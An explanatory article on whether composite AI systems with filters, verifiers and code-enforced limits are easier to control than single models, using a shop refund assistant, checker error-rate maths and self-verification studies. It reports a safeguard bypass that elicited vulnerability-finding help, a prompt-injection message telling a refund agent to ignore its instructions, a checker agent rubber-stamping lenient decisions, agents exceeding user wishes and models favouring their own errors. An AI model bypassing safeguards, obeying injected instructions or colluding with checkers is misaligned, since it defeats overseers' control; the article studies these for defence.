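# Are composite AI systems easier to control than single models?

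## What is a composite AI system, and what does controlling it mean?

A composite AI system uses several interacting parts to do a task, and at least one of them is an AI model. The other parts might be a search engine that fetches documents, a second model that checks the first model's answers, or ordinary program code that enforces a rule. Researchers more often call this a "compound AI system". A single model, by contrast, is one trained model whose output goes directly to the user, with no separate part able to change or block it. In most of the systems below, the central model is a large language model, a statistical model that predicts how a text continues. Developers cannot specify its behaviour rule by rule, as they can with ordinary software, so they shape it through training, with imperfect results. Advocates of composite systems argue that surrounding the model with other parts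 controls its behaviour better than training alone does.

The term "compound AI system" comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a February 2024 essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. In it, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound system as one that handles AI tasks with "multiple interacting components", including repeated calls to models, search components and external tools. A later survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), counts even prompt-writing techniques as components but excludes systems whose makers only trained the model further. Another, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), keeps the Berkeley definition and notes that many people use "multi-agent system" or "language model pipeline" for much the same thing.

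These definitions all specify which parts a system has, but not what the parts are for. A chatbot with a search engine is composite under all of them, yet no part of it can stop a bad answer. Control depends on whether some part can check the model's output before it reaches a user or takes effect. The generator is the model that produces the answer or action. A checker is any component that accepts or rejects what the generator produces. The two main kinds of checker are filters, which screen for forbidden content such as abuse or private data, and verifiers, which check whether an answer is correct.

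### The Berkeley claim

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons for building compound systems, most of them to do with quality, cost and up-to-date information. On control, they argued that training influences a neural network, but "it is nearly impossible to guarantee that a model will avoid certain behaviors", whereas a developer who builds a system can also filter the model's output. They made a similar argument about trust. Even the best language models state falsehoods fluently, but a system can cite documents it has retrieved so that readers can check them, or it can check facts automatically. Elsewhere in the essay, they argued that an application that must answer only from files a given user may open needs something outside the model to enforce the permissions, because training exposes a model to its whole training set.

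The essay gives no experiment to support this argument. Its results measure performance and do not compare how often a filtered system and a well-trained model misbehave. For instance, Google's Gemini model scored 90.04% on a broad knowledge test when the system drew 32 answers and took the most common one if enough of them agreed, compared with 83.7% with simpler prompting. The reasoning also has a gap. Many filters are themselves trained models, and if training cannot guarantee that a model avoids a behaviour, it cannot guarantee that such a filter catches it. The essay also acknowledges that adding a content filter to a chatbot can open security holes that the model alone did not have.

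Many developers seem to have reached the same view in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study that Zaharia co-led, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents, meaning systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and the researchers concluded that organisations deliberately give up capability for controllability. Of the 22 respondents who said how many models they used, 59% used more than one. But the interviewed teams said they used extra models because of cost, the need to handle speech or chemistry, and prompts that broke when they moved to a newer model. For control, they relied on simpler measures like read-only access, fixed sequences of steps and human approval. The survey is decent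 evidence of what builders do and why, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether their systems misbehave less.

### Three meanings of "control"

Someone who calls composite systems easier to control may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Control can mean restricting what a system outputs. For example, a filter can block any reply that contains a customer's home address, regardless of how the address got there. Such a safeguard works independently of the generator, so a developer can replace the generator and keep the constraint. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) count this as an advantage in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*.

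Control can also mean changing behaviour quickly, without retraining the generator. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and had got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that within about two weeks the company trained a new classifier, a smaller model that sorts requests into allowed and blocked, and that it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Developers can change a single model's behaviour even faster by rewriting its written instructions, and 14 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on instructions to off-the-shelf models with no further training. But a filter such as this classifier still works when the generator fails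 to follow its instructions.

The last meaning of control is having evidence in advance about how the system will behave. A checker helps because it gives a yes-or-no verdict, which a tester can count over thousands of cases. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to the whole system. Gravara and colleagues list finding the component that caused a drop in quality as an open problem, since errors pass from one stage to the next.

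A shop that blocked every outgoing message containing the word "refund" would be restricting its system tightly, and could undo the restriction by deleting one line of code, but it still wouldn't know whether its other messages were true.

### A shop's assistant

An online shop might use an assistant that answers customers and issues refunds. The assistant has a generator model, a document search, a content filter, a second model that checks claims against shop policy, and code that caps refunds at $100. The policy allows refunds on faulty goods for 90 days and on other goods for 30. A customer asks for a refund on a $45 kettle delivered six weeks ago, saying that it leaks.

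1. The document search fetches the order record and the relevant passages of the policy, and adds them to the generator's input.
2. The generator drafts a reply granting the refund, together with an instruction to pay out $45.
3. The content filter scans the draft for insults, card numbers and other customers' details, and finds none.
4. The verifier compares the draft's claims with the policy. The draft puts the kettle under the 90-day rule for faulty goods, which is right.
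5. The code compares $45 with the price paid and with the cap. Both conditions hold, so the payment goes through and the reply goes out.

The document search can improve a draft but cannot stop one, so it is not a checker. The refund cap is a deterministic check, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input. It can therefore support guarantees that the two model-based checkers cannot.

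Where a check runs matters as much as how good it is. Some software runs checks while the generator is working to save time, so a payment could go out before the check finishes. OpenAI's manual *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check first when starting the main agent is too costly or risky, and placing validation next to the tool that has the side effect. In the shop, the cap would be built into the refund function itself, so that no refund can bypass it.

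Now suppose the draft had told the customer that faulty goods can be refunded for a full year. The verifier rejects it, and the system can respond in three ways. It can withhold the draft and send a standard apology, which is safe but leaves the customer without an answer. It can return the draft to the generator with the reason for the rejection. Retrying often produces a correct answer, but it also creates another chance for the same verifier to approve a wrong one. Or it can pass the case to an employee, which costs wages and depends on the employee's attention.

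Deployed systems mix these responses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user what to do, or ends the run if no user is present. The company built the checker partly because human approval had become a weak check, with users accepting 93% of permission requests. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a system similar to the shop's. Model-based filters, a moderation service and fixed rules screen each incoming message before a refund agent acts on it. One example is a message that demands a $1,000 refund and tells the agent to ignore its instructions. Under the guide's approach, large refunds and repeated failures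 go to a person.

Adding a second agent to check the first can help less than expected. In the trial described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small office shop, and a second agent had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the second agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic attributed this partly to the two agents sharing an underlying model, which gave them many of the same weaknesses. Fixed procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more. However, Anthropic changed models, tools and instructions over the same months, so the trial does not show how much any one change contributed.

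### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it blocks. The two rates therefore have different denominators.

Take 1,000 drafts from the shop's assistant, of which 50 contradict the policy and 950 are fine. The verifier gives every draft a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the system rejects any draft that scores at or above a threshold. With invented but plausible numbers:

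| Threshold | Bad drafts let through | False acceptance rate | Good drafts blocked | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 19 of 950 | 2% |
| 30 | 4 of 50 | 8% | 95 of 950 | 10% |

The trade-off follows from the definitions. For a threshold *t*, the false acceptance rate is the probability that a bad draft scores below *t*, and the false rejection rate is the probability that a good draft scores *t* or more. Lowering *t* can only reduce the false acceptance rate and can only raise the false rejection rate. Both rates could be zero only if every bad draft scored higher than every good one, but in practice the scores overlap.

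Here the stricter threshold catches six more bad drafts and blocks 76 more good ones. It is worth using if sending a bad draft to a customer costs the shop more than about 13 times as much as blocking a good one. Because good drafts are so much more common than bad ones, two thirds of the drafts the verifier blocks at the stricter setting are good.

Claude Code's checker shows the same trade-off. A quick filter, instructed to err towards blocking, flags actions, and a slower reasoning stage then reviews them. Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick filter alone had a false rejection rate of 8.5% and a false acceptance rate of 6.6%. With both stages, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. Because the slower stage reviews only flagged actions, it can release them but can't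 block anything the filter missed, so adding it can only lower the first rate and raise the second. The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

To lower both rates together, a developer needs a better checker. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic says it built a better classifier in August 2026 by rewriting the rules and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocked biology requests fell by about 85%. The company also says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it gives no false acceptance rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from a looser threshold.

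### When "a model" is already a system

Much of what companies sell as a model is composite. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers examine every request to Claude Fable 5.2, including files and search results, and many blocked requests go to a weaker model. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get this fallback only if they set it up, so one product name covers systems that behave differently. In Claude Code, the action checker is now on by default for users on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 as a "unified system" of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, and announced a plan to merge them into one model. The router makes GPT-5 composite but not a checked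 system, because it chooses which model answers and doesn't reject anything.

Anyone comparing "the model" with "the system" has to specify which components count as the model. For example, Anthropic released two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that use the same underlying model with different safeguards. A test of Fable 5 as sold measures the model and its classifiers together.

Models that review their own work are also hard to classify as single or composite. Gravara and colleagues list Self-Refine, a method in which one model criticises and rewrites its own answer, as an example of a verifier. Whether it counts as one here depends on how the verdict is used. A model that corrects its reasoning before answering is still a single model, because no separate part can withhold the answer if the correction fails. If ordinary code calls the same model again for a verdict and withholds the answer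 when the verdict is "no", the system is composite, even though it contains only one trained model.

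## Should a single model be the one source of truth?

Software engineers use "single source of truth" for the one place where a system records a fact. Every other part looks the fact up there, so no two copies can disagree. Applied to AI, the phrase means that one model holds the rules, interprets them and decides what to do, and no other component can overrule it. The shop's assistant would then lose its filter, its verifier and its refund cap. The generator would learn the refund policy from its training and instructions, and its replies and payments would go out unchecked.

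Few developers would rely on a single model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written long documents meant to build good behaviour into the model, and both still use separate checks. But the arguments for relying on one model also matter for systems with checkers, because they affect how much of the work a developer should leave to the generator.

### Arguments for one model

A single model gives a developer one place to specify behaviour. Suppose the shop extends its ordinary refund period from 30 days to 45. With one model, an employee changes one passage in the instructions. In the composite assistant, the verifier has its own copy of the policy and will reject correct replies until someone updates that copy. Training is simpler too, because a developer can train one model on the whole task. In a composite system, changing one component can make another work less well if the developer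 tuned it to the first component's old output. When a single model gives a wrong answer, nobody has to work out which of five components failed.

These are good reasons to have one specification, an exact statement of what an output must satisfy, but it doesn't have to be inside a model. The shop could keep its policy in a single file that the generator, the verifier and the code all read. Holding a single model responsible for a failure doesn't explain the failure, since no line in a trained model corresponds to the refund rule. In a composite system, a log showing that the verifier passed a bad draft at least narrows the search for the cause.

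The generator also has the whole context, including the full conversation, the order record and the policy, while a filter that sees only part of a conversation can easily misjudge it. Developers can give a checker the same context, though this takes more time and computation. They may not always want to, because context can also mislead. For example, a customer might falsely claim that a manager has already approved a $900 refund. The generator may accept the claim, but the refund cap still applies because its code checks only the amount.

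Separate parts can also contradict each other. The generator might tell a customer to expect a refund that the payment code then blocks. A single model avoids this failure, but it can still contradict itself. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two customers with the same leaking kettle may get different answers. Disagreement between components can also be useful because it can prompt the system to stop and ask an employee, a warning that is missing when a single model is confidently wrong.

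The most serious argument is that recognising a bad answer may take as much understanding as producing a good one. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a heater that her late father ordered, and the policy does not mention such cases. A simple verifier has nothing to compare the draft reply with. The best judge of the reply may be the most capable model available, which is probably the one that wrote it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that under standard cryptographic assumptions there can be models for which no filter much weaker than the model catches every harmful case. The paper adds that if the filter were as capable as the model, developers would have to make the filter safe too, and if they could do that, they might as well use it instead of the model.

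The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any model now in use is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A refund above $100 is easy to recognise, however capable the model that proposed it. So the argument from judgement applies to open-ended questions such as the heater, and gives no reason to remove the cap. A checker also doesn't have to be safer than the generator to be useful, because two equally capable models could catch some of each other's errors if they don't make the same ones.

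### Two attempts to put control inside the model

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a reason close to the argument from judgement. As models take more consequential actions, they need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

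The Spec also sets out whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new versions, notes that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which rank highest. That makes the Spec almost a single source of truth in the engineering sense, but it is a text, and OpenAI has to train the model to follow it.

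OpenAI discusses how judgement and obedience can conflict in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise what the person may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them. For instance, it can mention that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The new Spec also requires the model to support correction and shutdown, so even OpenAI's account of good behaviour assumes that people outside the model can overrule it.

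Anthropic has leaned further towards judgement. *Claude's constitution* says a model can be guided by clear rules and decision procedures, or by good judgement and sound values applied in context. It acknowledges that rules have benefits, including transparency. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasising character and virtue and the Spec as a set of rules for action, and thinks that the October revision widened the difference. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they help little with difficult cases. The choice between rules and judgement affects how much evidence a developer can gather in advance. A tester can try a rule against a thousand cases and count the breaches. Good judgement is harder to test, because people first have to agree on what it would have meant in each case.

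Neither document can guarantee that a model behaves as it describes. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Other developers face the same problem with less experience. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

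### Arguments against one model

OpenAI's models do not always follow its Spec, which illustrates the Berkeley essay's objection that training cannot guarantee a model's behavior. Trained checkers are not guaranteed to work either, but a bad answer from a single model goes straight to the user, while in a composite system it reaches the user only if the checker misses it.

A single model also repeats its errors. If it wrongly learned in training that every product has a one-year guarantee, every customer who asks may get the same wrong answer. Ten human employees would be unlikely to share the same misunderstanding. On the other hand, correcting the model changes all its answers at once, which a manager can't expect when correcting ten employees. But someone has to find the error first, and a single model has no separate part that looks for errors, so much depends on whether it can find its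 own.

### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

A model may leave an error in its answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer was in the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The versions were otherwise identical, so a model that corrected the user but not itself must have had the knowledge to correct both.

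Tsui tested 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted mistakes, and 448 harder problems containing mistakes that language models had really made. For each model, Tsui computed

gap = 1 − (share solved with the error in the model's reply) ÷ (share solved with the error in the user's message).

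Suppose a model reached the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error, but only 21% of the time after the same error in its own reply. Its gap would be 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The actual average across the 14 models was 64.5%.

This figure is a relative drop measured on errors that Tsui planted, not the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking. Tsui cautions that it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use. In a smaller test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as somebody else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

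This smaller number is more useful for a developer considering the same model as a verifier. It suggests that showing the model its own answer in a fresh message would correct about one error in ten at best. A verifier might do somewhat better, since it only has to detect an error, while Tsui's main test required a correct final answer.

The large gap on planted errors seems to come mostly from habits learned in training. People who write or rate training examples prefer polished answers, so few examples show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. In several widely used training sets, the typical example contains no "wait", "however" or similar correction word. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the gap by 89.3% on average. Further training on 5,306 examples rich in corrections cut it by 76.0% in the one model that Tsui retrained.

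A model can accept its own wrong answers even when a second call presents them as somebody else's, so habit isn't the whole problem. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement on questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, without access to the correct ones. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

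Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were simply lenient with everyone by having each of the six judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. They then fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how plausible each model's errors were. Every verifier still favoured its own errors. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the verifier had produced it. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept between about 78% and 93% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

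The verifiers did not know whose answers they were judging, so bias toward a particular source cannot explain this. A more likely explanation is that the model misreads the image in the same way twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it arrived at the same answer, or a compatible one, 79.0% of the time. Accuracy also fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds in which the model revised its answers in response to its own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end, and the model had approved them.

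These were weak models on a hard task. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected, was about 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a side test, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. So the 71.0% is probably a poor guide to how well a strong model would check a refund against a written policy. The models' preference for their own errors is better evidence of a general problem, because it appeared in all six models after the researchers accounted for leniency.

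Jin and colleagues also found a way to improve self-checking without another model. In their method, the model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers disagree, the system turns the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a shadow lies on the left or the right. The model answers that question in a fresh call, without seeing either earlier answer, and in a last call decides which of the two the observation supports. The system keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it.

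This lowered the average false acceptance rate to about 40% and raised balanced accuracy to 61%. Part of the benefit came from a step in which the model looks at the image without seeing either answer. When the researchers removed that step, false acceptance on a test subset rose from 53% to 69%. That weakens the argument that the best judge is always the one with the whole context. The result also doesn't support relying on a single model, because the method is a composite system in which ordinary code divides the work into separate calls and can revoke an approval.

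### Do reasoning models narrow the gap?

Tsui's gap is much smaller in reasoning models, and sometimes negative. Their training examples contain many corrections, with a median of 30 to 170 correction words per example in the two large sets Tsui examined. One 70-billion-parameter model retrained on such examples had a gap of 11% on the trivial questions, and −3% and −5% on the two harder question sets. The negative values mean that the model recovered slightly more often from an error in its own reply than from one in the user's message.

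Training models directly to check answers also helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after such training, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately, and the skill carried over to solutions from other models. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports more mixed results. Models that checked and revised their own reasoning fixed more answers than they broke, but over repeated rounds they became worse at recognising correct answers among those still under revision. Larger models were not consistently better at checking.

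Some of that decline is probably a selection effect. An answer stays under revision because the model keeps rejecting it, so the correct answers left in later rounds are the ones the model is worst at recognising. The same applies to any reasoning model that checks its own answers. Its errors are the ones it missed when checking before it answered, so a second check by the same model starts with the cases it handles worst.

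Newer models are therefore much less likely to fail to use the knowledge they have, which is the failure that Tsui isolated. It is harder to say whether they also favour their own errors less, because Jin and colleagues tested only small models that interpret images. In the shop, a reasoning model would probably send out fewer wrong replies. That supports relying on the model, but it is a weaker reason to let the model approve its own refunds, because a false belief about the policy can persist however carefully the model reasons.

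### Drexler's case for many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler made the most ambitious argument for dividing the work. He proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. Many writers on AI risk had assumed instead that very capable AI would be a single agent with broad knowledge and goals of its own.

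The argument starts from the observation that researchers build AI systems for particular tasks and increasingly automate the research itself. If that continues, one of the available services will be developing new services. Anyone who needs a new task done could then have a system built for it, and the collection of systems could do anything a general agent could, without any one of them having to be a general agent.

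Drexler attributed the gain in safety to the boundaries. Developers can test a service against a defined task, and people can compare plans from competing services before acting on any of them. He also argued that such services need not each be trustworthy. If they differ in their training and information and share no memory, they will struggle to collude, and each can help expose faults in the others. The shop's refund function is a small example of a bounded service. It can pay out up to $100 and do nothing else, so an error elsewhere in the assistant can cost at most $100 per payment.

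The main objection is that integrated agents may outcompete bounded services. An agent that handles a whole task can carry what it learns from one step to the next, and its developers can train it on the final result. Services lose time and information whenever one hands work to another, and human review slows them further. A company that removed the boundaries might offer a faster and cheaper product, and its competitors would then face pressure to follow. Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without such agents, not that nobody would build them. Whether companies will choose to do without them remains open.

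The evidence so far is mixed. The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that many businesses will give up some capability for control. But most of the teams they interviewed used off-the-shelf general models, so a "refund service" and a "policy-checking service" may be the same model with different instructions and permissions. This setup keeps Drexler's limits on what each part can do but loses much of the variety he relied on for cross-checking. Anthropic saw the same weakness in its office shop.

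Copies of one model can still achieve things together that one copy can't. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which a designer gives different instructions to several copies and combines their outputs. For instance, a designer who wants a balanced reading list might ask each copy for readings on a different topic and merge the lists. The paper proves that combining outputs can produce results that no instruction to a single copy would elicit, but only when the way the outputs combine meets specific conditions. The proof covers what a designer can get the copies to produce, not whether one copy will notice another's mistakes.

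### Practitioners who want separate checkers

Some practitioners have concluded that the checker should come from a different source than the generator. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields from defence to banking. A senior architect in telecoms argued that when AI writes both the code and its guardrails, a separate AI system should write each. The architect compared this with the old rule that developers should not write the tests for their own code: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should."

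The comparison fits the medical image results. A programmer who has misunderstood a requirement will write a test that contains the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass. Only this architect called outright for separate development, but others had adopted weaker versions of the idea. An interviewee in educational technology described checking one model's output with a different model, and another in financial analytics used several models to cross-check one another. The head of a national digital platform instead described a team that treats the model as untrusted and never gives it citizens' raw personal data, so the data stays protected even if no checker notices a mistake.

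The interviews show what experienced engineers believe but include no measured failure rates. Bosch and colleagues chose the participants for variety, so the sample cannot show how common these views are. The interviewees' case for separate development also assumes that separately built models make different mistakes, which experiments would need to test. The cost of separation is more certain, since it can mean paying for duplicate models and more complicated infrastructure. Bosch and colleagues found that organisations with less demanding requirements tend to avoid this expense and rely on staged testing or on monitoring results in use.

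## How much does each added check reduce the failure rate?

How much an added check reduces the failure rate depends on how often the checkers miss the same errors. The engineers who want separately built checkers assume this will be rare. Three or four mediocre checkers make a very reliable system if they miss errors independently. But if they mostly miss the same errors, a fourth check may catch almost nothing new, and can even leave users with a larger share of wrong answers than three checks would.

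### One check

Let *c* be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and *p* its false acceptance rate. Of all the answers, a share *ct* is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *c*)*p* is wrong and accepted. Bayes' rule then gives the reliability, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct:

reliability = *ct* ÷ (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*p*)

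The failure rate is the share of delivered answers that are wrong, or one minus the reliability. In the shop, 950 of 1,000 drafts were good. At its looser threshold, the verifier accepted 98% of those and 20% of the 50 bad ones. So 931 good drafts and 10 bad ones went out, and the failure rate fell from 5% to 1.1%.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. The shop's drafts start at 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. A check multiplies the odds by *t*/*p*, which here is 0.98/0.20 = 4.9, raising them to about 93 to 1. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however many answers it rejects.

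### Several independent checks

Now suppose that *k* checkers examine each answer and the system delivers it only if all of them accept. The checkers are independent if, among the wrong answers, knowing that one checker accepted an answer tells you nothing about whether another will, and likewise among the correct ones. In that case every check multiplies the odds by the same factor:

odds after *k* checks = *c*/(1 − *c*) × (*t*/*p*)^*k*

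Adding three such verifiers one at a time would raise the shop's odds from 19:1 to 93:1, then 456:1, then about 2,235:1. The failure rate would fall to 1.1%, then 0.22%, then 0.045%. Each check removes about four fifths of the remaining failures, so the failure rate falls exponentially as checks are added. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, credits this rule to Hidayet Aksu, who called it the Odds Law. However, three verifiers would also block 56 of every 950 good drafts, compared with 19 for one.

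### When two checkers miss the same errors

Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it changes the result a great deal. For each wrong answer, let *X*₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it, and define *X*₂ the same way for the second checker. The averages of *X*₁ and *X*₂ over the wrong answers are the two false acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *X*₁*X*₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept, so its average is the joint failure rate, the share of wrong answers that get past both.

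The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here it is

covariance = joint failure rate − *p*₁*p*₂

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

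*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives this formula for two models that judge the same false claims. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest comes from shared mistakes.

If two checkers each miss 1 wrong answer in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same wrong answer 1 time in a million. If the correlation ρ between their misses is only 0.1, the correlation term adds 0.1 × 0.000999, or about 1 in 10,000, which makes joint misses about a hundred times more common. When the first checker misses an error, the second then misses it about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

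The same correlation matters far less for weak checkers. Two of the shop's verifiers, each missing 20% of bad drafts, would jointly miss 4% if independent and 5.6% at ρ = 0.1. Multiplying two failure rates therefore produces the largest relative error for very good checkers, where the predicted joint failure rate is lowest.

Whatever the correlation, the joint failure rate cannot exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂. If all checkers must accept an answer, adding one never lets more wrong answers through, but the benefit can vary widely. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, checkers with miss rates of 10% and 5% jointly miss 0.5% of errors if their misses are independent. In the worst case, the weaker checker also misses every error the better one misses, so the joint rate stays at 5% and adding the weaker checker has no benefit.

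Replacing the second checker with one that differs more from the first may help little if the new checker is less accurate. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of errors. If the second also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.4, the formula gives 4.6% of errors undetected. If the replacement misses 20% and the correlation falls to 0.2, 4.4% go undetected.

### Why later checks catch less

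With three or more checkers, pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all the checkers miss an error. Two groups can have the same correlations between every pair and still differ in this joint failure rate. Predicting it requires an account of why checkers miss the same errors.

Han's explanation is that some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose a generator produces 100 wrong answers. Fifty are obvious, and any one check accepts each of them with probability 10%. The other 50 are subtle, and a check accepts each with probability 50%. The first check accepts about 5 obvious errors and 25 subtle ones, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Most of the errors that reach the second check are therefore subtle, and it accepts about 13 of the 30, or 43%. A third check accepts about 48% of what is left. The rate rises because earlier checks have removed most of the obvious errors,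 even though each check is as good as the first.

In general, let *p* vary from one wrong answer to the next. An error with a given *p* survives *k* checks with probability *p*^*k*, so the share of all errors that survive is the average of *p*^*k*. If the checkers never reject a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

reliability after *k* checks = *c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × average of *p*^*k*)

If *p* were the same for every error, the checks would be independent. When *p* varies, the average of *p*^*k* is larger than *m*^*k*, where *m* is the average of *p*, so more errors survive than independence predicts. The correlation between two checks on the same error is the variance of *p* divided by *m*(1 − *m*). In the example with obvious and subtle errors, it is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19.

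Han works through an example in which *p* follows a Beta distribution, a curve over values between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it rises to (*a* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*) among errors that have already passed *j* checks. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 1.63, one check accepts 30% of errors and the correlation is 0.3. In this example, half of the generator's answers are correct.

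| Number of checks | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate with correlation 0.3 | Chance that the last check accepts an error that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

With five checks, the system is 95.3% reliable, while the independence formula predicts 99.8%. The system therefore fails about 20 times as often as the formula predicts, and with ten checks it fails about 3,000 times as often. Both columns show the same figure for one check, so a developer who has measured only one check can't tell which column applies.

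With many checks, the failure rate in this model falls roughly in proportion to *k*^−*b*, so here doubling the number of checks eventually cuts failures to about a third. If the checks were independent, going from five to ten would cut failures about 400-fold.

For simplicity, the model assumes that every check has the same chance of accepting a particular error and that, given this chance, the verdicts are independent. These assumptions suit repeated calls to one checker, or several checkers with the same weaknesses, better than the shop's mixture of filter, verifier and code. The model uses a Beta curve because it is mathematically convenient. Han tested the method only on synthetic data, using 4,000 errors generated from the model's own assumptions. Fitted to eight verdicts per error, it predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, when the true figure was 95.3%. So the fitting method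 works if the model is right, but the test gives no evidence that real checkers behave this way. The paper's evidence for large blind spots is also weaker than it appears, because Han misreads Tsui's 64.5% as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking.

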